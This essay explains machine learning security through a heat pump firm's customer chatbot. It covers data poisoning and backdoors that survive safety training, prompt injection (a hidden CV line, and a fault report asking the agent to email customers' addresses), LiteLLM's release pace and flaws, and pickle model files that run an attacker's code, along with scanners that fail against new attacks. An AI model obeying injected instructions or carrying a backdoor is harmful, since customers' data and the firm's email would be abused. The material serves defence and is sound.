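# Keeping Machine Learning Systems Secure While Methods and Tools Change

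## What has to be protected in a machine learning system?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a training program adjusts a very large set of numbers until they fit example data. The finished numbers and the recipe for calculating with them make up a model. Somebody also has to gather the data, write the code that loads the numbers, keep a server running and, increasingly, connect the model to other programs through which it can act. All of this makes up the machine learning system, and an attacker can target any part of it.

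*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues the attacks that exploit the statistical way models work. It sorts them by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong or hostile output, getting private information, or getting round the owner's restrictions on its use. It also points out that AI is software and inherits many of software's older weaknesses, so its owner faces both sets of problems.

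A hypothetical firm of fifteen people sells and repairs heat pumps, and wants a page on its website where customers can ask about installation and faults. An engineer downloads a free language model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that hosts trained models. She fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on old customer emails and sets it up to search the manuals. Later she connects it to the order database and an email account so it can check a delivery date or confirm a visit.

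Security engineers start by writing down a threat model: what needs protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do. Here it might list the customers' addresses and the firm's outgoing email as the things to protect, and the attacker as a fraudster who can type anything into the chat box and send in documents but has no password to the firm's machines. If the fraudster had a password, most of the defence would have to change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which examined deployed systems with millions of users, recommends also writing down what the attacker stands to gain, because defence mostly works by making an attack unprofitable.

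A vulnerability is a weakness that such an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method for using that weakness, either a piece of code or a crafted input. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft guide for NIST (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), counts bad settings, misplaced trust and out-of-date risk analysis as vulnerabilities, along with coding mistakes. This matters to the heat pump firm because it writes little code but chooses many settings.

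### The parts and their suppliers

The firm has never seen most of the training data. The model's developer collected it, largely from the public web, and few developers of large models publish key details of their sources. An attacker who gets text into that collection can poison it by planting examples that teach the model something the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe one way to do this. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys a domain on the list can replace the old page with new content. Poisoning a fairly small share of the data can be enough to create a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers behaviour nobody sees in normal use. The risk to the firm's own contribution, the old customer emails, is theft by someone who can get the model to repeat the names, addresses and complaints in them.

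Training turns data into weights, the numbers in the model file. The firm gets them from the developer through the hub, or from a third party who has compressed the model to fit a cheaper machine. Either supplier could provide a model with a backdoor in it, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and safety training. They also cite work in which a model that looked harmless at full precision became harmful when its weights were rounded to compress it, so testing the original doesn't show that the compressed copy is safe. Loading some model files can also run instructions hidden inside them, before the model has answered anything. Public weights also help attackers build misleading inputs. Evtimov and colleagues note that the most efficient way to do this is to calculate the input from the model's own weights, and anybody can download the same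 file as the firm. The firm's fine-tuning changes the weights a little, which may or may not stop the attack from working.

Configuration files hold the system's settings. Some come with the downloaded model, such as the rules for cutting text into the units the model processes. The firm writes others: the system prompt (instructions placed before every customer's question), the list of tools the model may use, and the database password. Anyone who can edit these files can change how the service behaves without touching the weights, and read access alone may be enough to steal the password. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) therefore recommends giving configuration parameters the same protection as weights and checking continuously for passwords stored in plain text.

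The service also depends on libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote. The engineer installs perhaps a dozen of these dependencies from a package registry, a public store such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). Most of them need packages of their own, so the dozen brings in many more transitive dependencies, written by company employees and volunteers she has never heard of. Library code normally runs with the service's own permissions, so a hostile release can read whatever the service can read. The engineer can limit unexpected changes by pinning, which means specifying the exact version of each dependency so that new releases aren't installed automatically. However, a pinned package also misses the fixes in new releases until somebody updates the pin.

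The inference server is the program that takes in questions, runs the model and sends back answers. It probably comes from an open-source project, and the firm runs it on a rented machine that faces the internet. An attacker who finds a flaw in it might read other customers' conversations, copy the fine-tuned weights, use the expensive processor for free or take over the machine. Even without a flaw, an attacker can overload the server with questions that need a lot of computing, so that customers get no answer.

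With the database and the email account attached, the model becomes an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools through which it can act. The firm supplies the database and an email company supplies the mailbox. The connectors may come from developers the firm does not know, and are often built to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for joining language models to outside tools and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, measures the stakes by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For this firm, that means reading every order and sending email in the firm's name. The attacker does not need to visit the chat page if the service will later process a document that the attacker wrote.

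The release pipeline is the set of automated steps that test, build and publish each new version of the service. The firm wrote the script for these steps, but they run on a hosting company's machines and use tools from several other suppliers. The pipeline holds the passwords for publishing, so anyone who controls it can ship a changed model, library or setting, and customers and colleagues will believe the change came from the firm.

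So the firm itself made only a small part of its service, namely some settings, a script, some fine-tuning on a few emails and the code that joins the pieces. An attack that reaches the firm through a component or supplier it trusts is a supply-chain attack. NIST suggests that the model's maker, the system's builder and the system's buyer agree on who does which security task. A free download seldom comes with such an agreement, and the tasks that nobody has taken on fall to one engineer. Her code for joining the pieces also needs checking. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them.

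### Software bugs and learned weaknesses

Suppose customers can upload photographs, and the server saves each one under whatever name the customer gave it. A customer could then overwrite the configuration file by giving a photograph the right name. To fix this bug, a programmer finds the faulty line and adds a check, and the server's maintainers release the change as a patch. If the server is public software, the flaw will usually get a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and other users can compare their version with the ones listed there. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write that security staff have learned to expect this pattern of a programming mistake followed by a simple, local correction. There are exceptions even in ordinary computing, such as the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which were in hardware and whose fixes came slowly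 and made computers slower.

Suppose the photograph shows an error code on a control panel, and an attacker has altered it so that the model reports a different code. This altered photograph is called an adversarial example. To make one, the attacker calculates how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would shift the model's answer, then changes all the pixels at once to push the model toward the wrong answer. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. The program's code works as intended, and the wrong answer comes from millions of weights acting together. Lohn and Hoffman explain that because data shaped the model, there is rarely a local error to correct. Partial remedies have serious drawbacks. In one contest, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and altered images still fooled it more than half the time.

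Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which text in the input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line asking for approval in a CV that a recruiter's model will process. In the heat pump service, an uploaded fault report could contain a line asking for the last ten customers' addresses by email. The service joins its own instructions and the customer's document into one text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Nothing in that calculation separates instructions from material to work on.

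Security people tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Vassilev and colleagues call the two flaws similar because both let instructions in through a channel meant for data. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Databases handle commands and data differently, so programmers could fix the underlying flaw with parameterised queries, which pass the form's text in a way that the database never runs as a command. Language models don't separate commands from data, and he thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed.

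The two accounts agree about the cause. David C seems to have the stronger argument about the prospects for a cure, and Vassilev and colleagues themselves cite a theoretical result that supports him. If a model has any chance of some unwanted behaviour, a prompt exists that will produce it, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer leaves the model open to attack. The result does not establish how hard that prompt is to find, and making it harder to find may be very useful.

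One incident can involve both a learned weakness and an ordinary design mistake. If the service emails those addresses to a stranger, it is partly because the model followed a hidden line, which no patch will reliably prevent, and partly because the email tool accepted any recipient. The engineer could fix the email tool in an afternoon by allowing only the address on the customer's own order. The model would still be as easy to mislead, but an attacker would gain much less by doing so.

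Learned weaknesses are also harder to look for. The firm can read open-source code, or pay someone to, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights in the same way. And because the firm fine-tuned its copy, it can no longer tell from a version number whether it has a weakness found in the original model. Lohn and Hoffman expect that users will more often have to try the exploit to find out. In 2022, they also judged that exploits against models were brittle and had done less harm in the world than in laboratories. Their example was a painted pattern that has to hide a missile launcher from a camera in every frame. That judgement fits prompt injection poorly, since one well-worded sentence in a document may be enough for an attack to work.

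### The secure-development cycle

Software producers have a fairly settled routine for limiting vulnerabilities. Booth and colleagues describe it in their draft, which revises the version 1.1 that NIST finished in February 2022. They list the practices in no required order, but in most organisations the practices form a cycle.

At the design stage, the engineer writes the threat model, decides what the service must never do, and has the design reviewed by somebody who wasn't involved in it. Booth and colleagues would accept automated checks instead of that person. NIST's 2024 guide for AI models recommends both, which is a lot of work for a firm of fifteen. Testing comes next, and includes attempts to break into the service as well as checks that it works. At release, she archives exactly what she shipped and publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone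 alters the files. She gives the new version to a few users before the rest and keeps a way to return to the old one. After release, she monitors the service and watches for reports of vulnerabilities in its dependencies. When she finds one, she judges how serious it is, repairs it or works around it, and looks for the cause so that she can avoid it in the next design. Booth and colleagues recommend doing as much of this as possible early, because security generally takes less effort and money at the design stage than after release.

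The routine depends on a system staying the same for a while. The draft never says this, but it follows from what the steps produce, since a design review covers one design and a test result applies to one version in one set-up. Booth and colleagues give a year as an example interval for reviewing security requirements, or sooner after a major incident or when new requirements arrive. They ask for a fresh evaluation when a firm puts somebody else's component to a substantially different use, and NIST's 2024 guide adds that developers should retest a model after retraining it or adding new data sources. These writers do expect change, but they expect it to be an event that somebody notices, with time afterwards to repeat the check.

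A program that changes only when its owner releases a new version fits that expectation well. The heat pump service fits it in part. The weights on the firm's disk and the pinned libraries stay the same until the engineer replaces them, but a connector that runs on its supplier's computers can change overnight without the firm releasing anything. NIST's 2024 guide offers limited help here because it doesn't cover the deployment and operation of AI systems, and this firm's work is mostly operating the service. Other parts may be too slow to change. Evtimov and colleagues saw models that engineers could not replace quickly because other code depended on the particular pattern of their outputs. In systems that worked from stored results, the old model, with any weaknesses it had, had to keep running beside the new one.

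## How does rapid change leave security behind?

Suppose the heat pump firm wants to switch between language models as prices change. Its engineer might install LiteLLM, an open-source library from the company BerriAI that lets a program call models from more than a hundred providers in one format. Larger organisations run LiteLLM as a gateway, a shared server through which all their programs reach their models. The gateway's code changes every week, and a flaw in it can be expensive because the gateway holds the passwords for the providers and the spending limits for each team.

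### One library's release history

LiteLLM went from version 1.82.7 on 24 March 2026 to 1.107.0 on 21 October, an increase of 25 minor versions (the middle number) in 211 days, or one every 8.4 days. The library's package page, BerriAI's *litellm 1.110.4* (2026), lists releases for every minor number in between, with their dates. Attackers had tampered with 1.82.7 and 1.107.0, and neither remains on the page.

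The 8.4-day figure mixes two numbering schemes, though. Before version 1.84.0, LiteLLM's maintainers raised the last number for each weekly release. They now raise the minor number instead and keep the last number for urgent fixes (Jiang, 2026, *LiteLLM release versioning is changing*). From 1.84.0 on 14 May to 1.106.0 on 18 October, there were 22 new minor numbers in 157 days, or one every 7.1 days. The list has 137 versions between the two compromised ones, including urgent fixes but not test builds, or about one every day and a half.

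A weekly release can be large. Version 1.100.0, from 6 September, added 242 models and three new ways for other programs to call the gateway. Its release notes, LiteLLM's *v1.100.0*, begin with seven changes in behaviour, several of which could break an existing set-up. Releases are hurried partly because users want a new model on the day its provider releases it. LiteLLM's blog index for 2026 lists three posts announcing same-day support for a new model and six incident reports between 10 and 24 February.

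According to LiteLLM's *Release Cycle*, the maintainers run only automated tests on nightly builds, but they also review each release candidate manually, give it to early testers for about a week, and do a second round of manual testing before the final version. The firm's own checks are harder to fit in. Booth and colleagues gave a year as an example interval for reviewing security requirements, but at this pace one library has about 52 minor releases a year.

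The engineer also cannot stay on a good version for long. LiteLLM's *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026) announced that from 29 June the maintainers would support only the four newest minor lines. With a new line each week, support for each lasts about four weeks. If she needs three days every four weeks to read the notes, test a new version and install it, she spends 15 percent of her working time on one of the dozen libraries she chose.

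In November the maintainers suspended that policy for a month to try a long-term-support line, 1.108, meant for users who want less change. The line had eighteen versions between 4 and 24 November. Some of them added new providers, and LiteLLM's *Changelog* tells users of at least one to change their settings before upgrading.

### Dependencies and silent changes

Pinning LiteLLM to one version does not pin its dependencies. It depends on about twenty other packages, most of which can be any version within a range. For example, OpenAI's client library can be any version from 2.20.0 up to 4.0.0, so two engineers who install the same version of LiteLLM a month apart may run different code. To prevent this, engineers need a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies.

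The lockfile for a large system would be very long. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, ranging from data collection tools to the servers that answer users. They asked a language model to suggest candidates for each job and kept a project only if a first-hand source documented its use in production. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which package managers resolve to 11,508 packages. These packages add nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. If each package released just one new version a year, about 32 would change every day on average.

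The heat pump firm would run only a small part of this stack, and perhaps no organisation runs exactly these 48 projects. The count also omits the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++, which Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow, and the graphics drivers and operating system, which a package manager does not track. The figure of 11,508 is therefore a rough guide to how much code a full production system may inherit, but it is little help in estimating any particular firm's exposure. It also doesn't show how many of the packages handle anything an attacker can reach.

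Some changes don't appear in a lockfile. For example, a firm that rents a model over the internet depends on weights that the provider can replace. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months. If the engineer had written a filter for harmful answers based on how the old model phrased its refusals, the filter might miss some harmful answers after a change of model, without crashing or raising an error. Restoring her own earlier files would not bring back a model that the provider no longer serves.

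Similar links exist inside the firm's own system. An embedding model turns text into numbers so that a program can compare passages by meaning, and the index used to find passages in the manuals works only with the embedding model that built it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no package manager records or enforces such pairings. If three parts change in the same fortnight and the answers get worse, the engineer may be unable to tell which part caused it unless the server recorded their versions with every answer. Missing version records would also slow her down if the answers had become unsafe.

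### Old assumptions in new places

A research prototype usually has one user, who runs it on their own machine with data they trust, so it needs no password or limit on request size. When somebody puts the same program on a network, the missing password becomes a vulnerability. Teams often do this without deciding to, because a demonstration works, people start relying on it, and rewriting it would delay the next feature.

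LiteLLM grew quickly. BerriAI published the first version on 27 July 2023, and nine days later it published sixteen versions in one day. The company now lists Stripe and Netflix among the library's adopters. Until version 1.100.0, a request for the spending logs loaded the whole table into memory. If the table was large, this could stall the process that also handled other users' requests. The maintainers don't say when they wrote that code, but it would have been harmless while the table was small.

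When one project copies code from another, a later fix to the original doesn't reach the copy, and a tool that compares package names with published vulnerabilities won't find the copy either. Duplicated code can become inconsistent even within one project. In LiteLLM's v1.99.0, the maintainers replaced about fifteen scattered checks for audit logging with one, and some of the old code had ignored a setting that was supposed to control it. Version 1.100.0 removed a second function for counting tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) that had been applying OpenAI's method to most of Anthropic's Claude models. The maintainers could search their own files for duplicates, but nobody keeps a list of the copies in other people's projects, and vulnerable code has already spread among inference servers through copying.

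Unsafe defaults tend to last because changing them breaks things for existing users. On 3 October, according to LiteLLM's *Release Notes* (2026), version 1.104.0 began enforcing the master key, the gateway's administrator password. It also disabled by default the MCP servers that the gateway starts as programs on its own machine. Both settings make sense for a server that holds so many passwords, but the maintainers had to warn users to review the breaking changes before upgrading. Maintainers who tighten a default get complaints that day from users whose service has stopped, while anyone harmed later by a loose default may never trace the harm to the setting.

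One way round this is to make the safe behaviour the default and let users switch back. LiteLLM's *v1.97.0rc1* describes a check on where a request may be sent, which callers could bypass by putting the same information in a different part of the request. The maintainers closed that route but kept three exceptions for administrators. In version 1.111.0 they changed how the gateway matches single sign-on accounts to users by email address, and again added a setting to restore the old method. This seems a reasonable compromise, since most users get the fix without doing anything, but the old weakness remains wherever an administrator turns on the exception and forgets about it.

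The last mechanism is releasing a feature before asking how someone might abuse it. LiteLLM lets an administrator attach a toolset, a list of permitted MCP tools, to a team. Before version 1.100.0, the gateway ignored these toolsets, so members could call every tool on the servers they had access to, including any the administrator had meant to forbid, such as one that deletes records. The maintainers do not explain how this happened, and they may well have had a threat model. But if it had listed a team member or an agent misled by prompt injection as a possible attacker, they would have had reason to try calling a forbidden tool, which would have exposed the flaw immediately.

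### A simple model of open flaws

A small calculation shows how these delays add up. Suppose each release brings *r* new flaws on average, releases come every *d* days, and a flaw stays open for *W* days. New flaws then arrive at a rate of *r/d* per day, and since each one stays for *W* days, the average number open at any time is

open flaws ≈ *rW/d*

If *r* = 0.1, *d* = 8.4 and *W* = 90, a user who installs every release would have an average of about 1.1 open flaws at any time (0.1 × 90 / 8.4), even though nine releases in ten introduce none. The value of *d* comes from LiteLLM's history, and the other two are invented. Halving *d* to 4.2 doubles the average to about 2.1, unless *W* also falls to 45. Averages for separate components add up, so 48 components with the original values would have about 51 open flaws in total.

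*W* starts when the flawed version reaches users and ends when the user installs the repair, so it includes the time before anyone notices the flaw. In release notes collected in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), the maintainers say that version 1.103.0 introduced a bug that could make a team's recorded spending go negative. BerriAI published that version on 27 September and a repair in version 1.108.6 on 12 November, 46 days later, not counting the time users took to install the repair. This is a single case and a billing bug, so it can't be used to estimate the average for security flaws.

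The weak point of the model is *r*. If the maintainers split the same work into twice as many releases, each release should bring about half as many flaws, and the total would stay the same. The amount of code changed per day, the number of flaws each change brings, and how long those flaws last probably matter more. Frequent releases reduce security mainly when they increase the total amount of new code or when each release gets less checking.

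### AI-written code and the reviewers

Programmers now use AI to write much of their code, so more code can change in a day. The best evidence on how this affects checking comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the product.

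He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between developers and anything that affected the whole company at once. It can't rule out that people also changed how they worked in other ways just when they started using AI.

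By April 2026, the average active developer at the company opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025. It is less clear how much of this increase AI caused. Using their preferred model, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to adopting AI and then using it more. Two other methods gave average effects of only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant. Whatever the cause, reviewers had more work on average, because the total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

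The company relied mostly on automated review to make up the difference. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Human reviewers also commented less often, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from one fell from about 39 to 21 percent. If the starting percentages hold for early 2025, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 percent of the old volume to 32 percent of a volume three times as large.

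Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and even fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and they suggest that much of the lost human review had not been catching serious mistakes.

The result is weaker for security, because developers undo a change when somebody notices that it has broken something, and a missing permission check breaks nothing. The toolset flaw in LiteLLM left every tool working, so a developer might not have noticed it. He et al. acknowledge that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain. A flat rate also means more bad changes when the volume triples. In the simple model, 3.1 times as many changes with the same chance of a flaw would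 raise the average from 1.1 to about 3.3.

The company was also unusual in that it put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new code repositories, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. A small open-source project may face a similar increase in code to review with fewer reviewers, because outsiders can also submit code. In LiteLLM's repository, the reference numbers rose from about 38,800 in the notes for version 1.100.0 to about 52,000 by mid-November. GitHub numbers bug reports and pull requests in one sequence, so the increase includes both, but people or automated tools still had to sort through more than 13,000 new items in under three months.

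### Faster repairs

Releasing often shortens the wait for repairs. A repair that is ready at a random moment waits, on average, half the interval between scheduled releases. That is about six months for a project that releases once a year, and three or four days for one that releases weekly. Small releases also make it easier to find the change that caused a problem and to go back to the previous version.

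LiteLLM's history supports this. On 9 August BerriAI released version 1.96.0 and, on the same day, patched the eight previous minor lines, going further back than its support policy required. The version list gives no reason for the patches, but they show that the maintainers could deliver a change to many users at once. In the company that He and colleagues studied, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. AI may therefore be shortening *W* while it increases the supply of flaws, though He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

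However, the gain from releasing more often shrinks quickly. Cutting the interval between releases from 8.4 days to 4.2 shortens the average wait by only 2.1 days. With the invented values, *W* falls from 90 days to about 88, so the number of open flaws barely changes. Maintainers can also release an urgent repair without waiting for the schedule. Once a project releases every week, most of *W* is likely to be the time people take to discover the flaw, write the repair and install it.

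Installing it has become more urgent because attackers also study patches. LiteLLM warned, on the blog where Jensen and Wang published *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to learn at once how to exploit the flaw it repairs. The company plans to give organizations fixes for the most serious flaws privately, and to publish those fixes only after the organizations have had time to upgrade. This would help those that get the fixes early, provided nobody leaks them. If the heat pump firm relies on the public package, it would get the repair at the same time as the attackers, and its engineer would still need three days to test it.

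## Why can loading a model still run an attacker's code?

Many model files can contain code that runs when someone opens them in Python. The heat pump firm's engineer knows that installing a library means running its code, but she probably thinks of a downloaded model as data, like a photograph or a spreadsheet. If a stranger has put a program inside the file, opening it can run that program with access to everything her account can reach. The model may still answer questions as normal afterwards.

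### How pickle rebuilds an object

A model in memory is a Python object made of smaller objects, such as layers, each with its own settings and tables of weights. To save the model, a program converts this structure into a sequence of bytes, which another program uses to rebuild the structure when it loads the model. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, and PyTorch, the library most developers use to build models, puts pickle data inside its model files.

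A pickle file contains instructions for building an object, and Python carries them out in order. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe the mechanism as a small virtual machine with a stack, a pile of values where each instruction adds items to the top or takes them off. Loading a table of weights goes roughly like this:

1. An import instruction names a function, for example one in PyTorch that creates a table of numbers. Python finds the function and puts it on the stack.
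2. More instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the size of the table.
3. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function, and puts the result on the stack.
4. A build instruction fills in any other settings of the new object.
5. A stop instruction ends the process, and the program that opened the file receives the object on top of the stack.

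Loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code because the file can make Python import and call a function. Pickle can save almost any Python object, and the author of a class can choose which function rebuilds it, so the format has no fixed list of acceptable functions. An attacker can name the function that runs operating system commands and supply a command as its argument. Python then runs the command while loading the file, with the permissions of the engineer who loads it. If the attacker keeps the original model's instructions in the file, the engineer also gets the working model she expected.

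*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows the instructions of a small model with and without an attacker's added code. The malicious version has a few extra instructions near the start that would delete every file on the computer.

Pickle's ability to run code when a file is loaded is a feature rather than a bug in Python, so a patch that removed it would also break legitimate files. Security researchers have warned about it publicly since 2011. According to Kellas and colleagues, almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. Some stole passwords, and others opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

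### A format without instructions

Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header is plain text in JSON, a common format for names and values, and lists the name and number type of each table of weights. The rest of the file is the weights. A loader only has to copy numbers into memory, and never calls a function named in the file. Outside auditors have reviewed the format.

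In exchange, a safetensors file can't hold the model's architecture (the plan for how its layers fit together), so the loading program has to get that from somewhere else.

Casey and colleagues followed 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated safetensors and were still being updated in 2024. More owners adopted the format over time, often through Hugging Face's conversion tool. Anyone can run this tool on any public repository to open a pull request with a safetensors copy of the model. Casey and colleagues collected more than 43,000 of these requests, and owners had ignored most of them. This is weak evidence that owners dislike the format, because some may have abandoned their models and others may not want a replacement file requested by a stranger. Developers who converted their models sometimes had loading errors or found that the model performed worse.

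In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories, those with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3 percent. The two figures don't show a fall from 45 to 9 percent, because *DITTO* counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier count covers old and new repositories together. Pickle could be rare in new repositories while old ones keep all their pickle files.

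The methods also differ. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions. Qin and colleagues started with extensions, then tested the files without a valid Hugging Face scan result and removed 580 that did not need pickle.

Kellas and colleagues also measured monthly downloads from popular repositories with pickle files ten times over about two years. Downloads kept rising and reached 2.1 billion. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of those users may never have opened the pickle copy. The remaining downloads, more than 400 million a month, were from repositories with only pickle.

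Pickle files can also return when new models are fine-tuned. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released the weights as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three with an extra pickle file containing the training settings.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's maintainers couldn't drop pickle without making old models unusable, so they restricted what a pickle file can do. A setting called `weights_only` makes PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, check every import against an allowlist, a list of permitted functions and classes. If a file imports anything else, loading stops with an error.

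The setting appeared in version 1.13 in late 2022, but users had to turn it on. According to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, the library began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and it changed for everybody in version 2.6. The newsletter Weekly Project News dates the release of 2.6 to 29 January 2025, so the safer behaviour was available for more than two years before it became the default. The delay occurred because the improvement breaks compatibility and PyTorch had to announce it as such. LiteLLM's loose defaults remain in place for the same reason.

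Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 219 of them (15.4 percent) had at least one file that the restricted loader would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. A user can add functions to the allowlist, but has to work out alone whether each one is safe. Some libraries turn the restriction off for their users. The text-analysis library flair does this in its own loading function, because its models need classes that PyTorch doesn't allow. An engineer who loads a flair model in the documented way may never see the setting.

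In April 2025, a flaw in the restriction became public, now listed as CVE-2025-32434. It let a crafted file run any code the attacker chose, even when the user had turned the restriction on. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10. The flaw existed because `torch.load` also accepted files in another PyTorch format, TorchScript, and sent them to a loader that the restriction did not cover. A thread on PyTorch's developer forum identifies the change in version 2.6.0 that fixed the flaw.

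Version 2.6 had come out in January, so users who upgraded promptly were already safe when the flaw became public. The flaw probably did the most harm to careful users of older versions, who had turned the restriction on and then opened files they would otherwise have avoided.

PyTorch's maintainers have continued to tighten other routes by which an attacker's code could run. Until recently, `torch.hub`, which fetches models together with their code, could run code from an unknown repository after printing only a warning. According to *pypi torch 2.11.0*, `torch.hub` now asks the user to confirm first. In another release, PyTorch made `torch.load` open safetensors files directly, so they no longer require a separate library.

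### Scanners and library policies

A scanner inspects a file before a user loads it. ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, list the functions that a pickle file imports and compare their names with an allowlist, a denylist of dangerous functions, or both. ModelTracer instead loads the file and monitors the program's requests to the operating system. Loading the file runs any hostile code in it, so ModelTracer needs an isolated machine.

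A function's name is often poor evidence of what it will do. For example, Python's `getattr` fetches part of an object by name. It is used to rebuild harmless image-recognition models in the YOLO family when they are loaded, but an attacker can also use it to reach something dangerous. A scanner that flags `getattr` will therefore flag all of these harmless models, while ignoring it may let an attack through.

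PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, gets its allowlist from the library that the model belongs to. It starts with the library's model class, finds the classes of that object's parts, then the classes of their parts, and continues until it finds no new ones. The resulting policy has one list of what a file may import and a shorter list of functions it may call. When a file imports something outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This helps because model files often contain training records that nobody needs afterwards.

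The policy has to change with the library. Making a new one took a median of 14 seconds, so a maintainer could do it at every release. But Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of their 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked. PickleBall also rejected a model made with an older version of its library, because the library's current version kept the class the model needed only as an unused stub.

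The policies are also looser than they need to be. Models for the speech library huggingsound import three things and call two functions, but the library's policy lets them import 767 and call 61. An attacker might build something harmful from the permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack.

DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, tries to determine what a function is for. It lets PyTorch or another framework find the pickle data as usual, then intercepts the data and steps through the instructions, recording the sensitive ones without running them. It discards the routine steps and uses a language model to check whether the rest look like steps for rebuilding a model. This takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for older scanners.

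### Three tests with different answers

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and three other tools on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, many of them from the PickleBall collection. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) designed three new types of attack, made 1,000 malicious files of each type, and tested five tools on these files and 3,000 harmless models.

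The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of harmless files that the tool flagged or refused to load, and the second is the share of malicious files it missed.

| Tool | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6.3% / 10.7% | 4.9% / 8.4% | 0% / 100% |
| PickleScan | not tested | 28.7% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Fickling | not tested | 99.5% / 1.2% | 94.5% / 0% |
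| ModelTracer | 0% / 47.6% | not tested | 0% / 10.6% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 37.7% / 0% | not tested | 1.8% / 32.0% |
| PickleBall | 20.2% / 0% | not tested | not tested |
| DITTO | not tested | 0.7% / 0% | not tested |

Qin and colleagues calculated each tool's rates only from the files it could analyse. ModelScan could analyse 79 percent of the files, and DITTO could analyse all of them.

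PickleScan caught every attack in Qin and colleagues' test, which mostly used attacks that other people had already found or published. It caught none in Pradhan and colleagues' test, which used attacks built to get past the lists. Its false alarm rates, 28.7 percent in the first test and zero in the second, differed because of the harmless files each team chose. Qin and colleagues deliberately included files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. Pradhan and colleagues used popular text-generation models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, and because one of those scanners is a version of PickleScan, a rate of zero was close to guaranteed.

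PickleBall's results also vary widely between libraries. Of the 252 harmless models, 76 came from the sentence_transformers library, and both PickleBall and PyTorch's loader opened all 76. Of the 51 models from the YOLOv11 library, PickleBall opened 15 and PyTorch's loader opened none. The engineer would learn more from the result for the library she uses than from the overall average.

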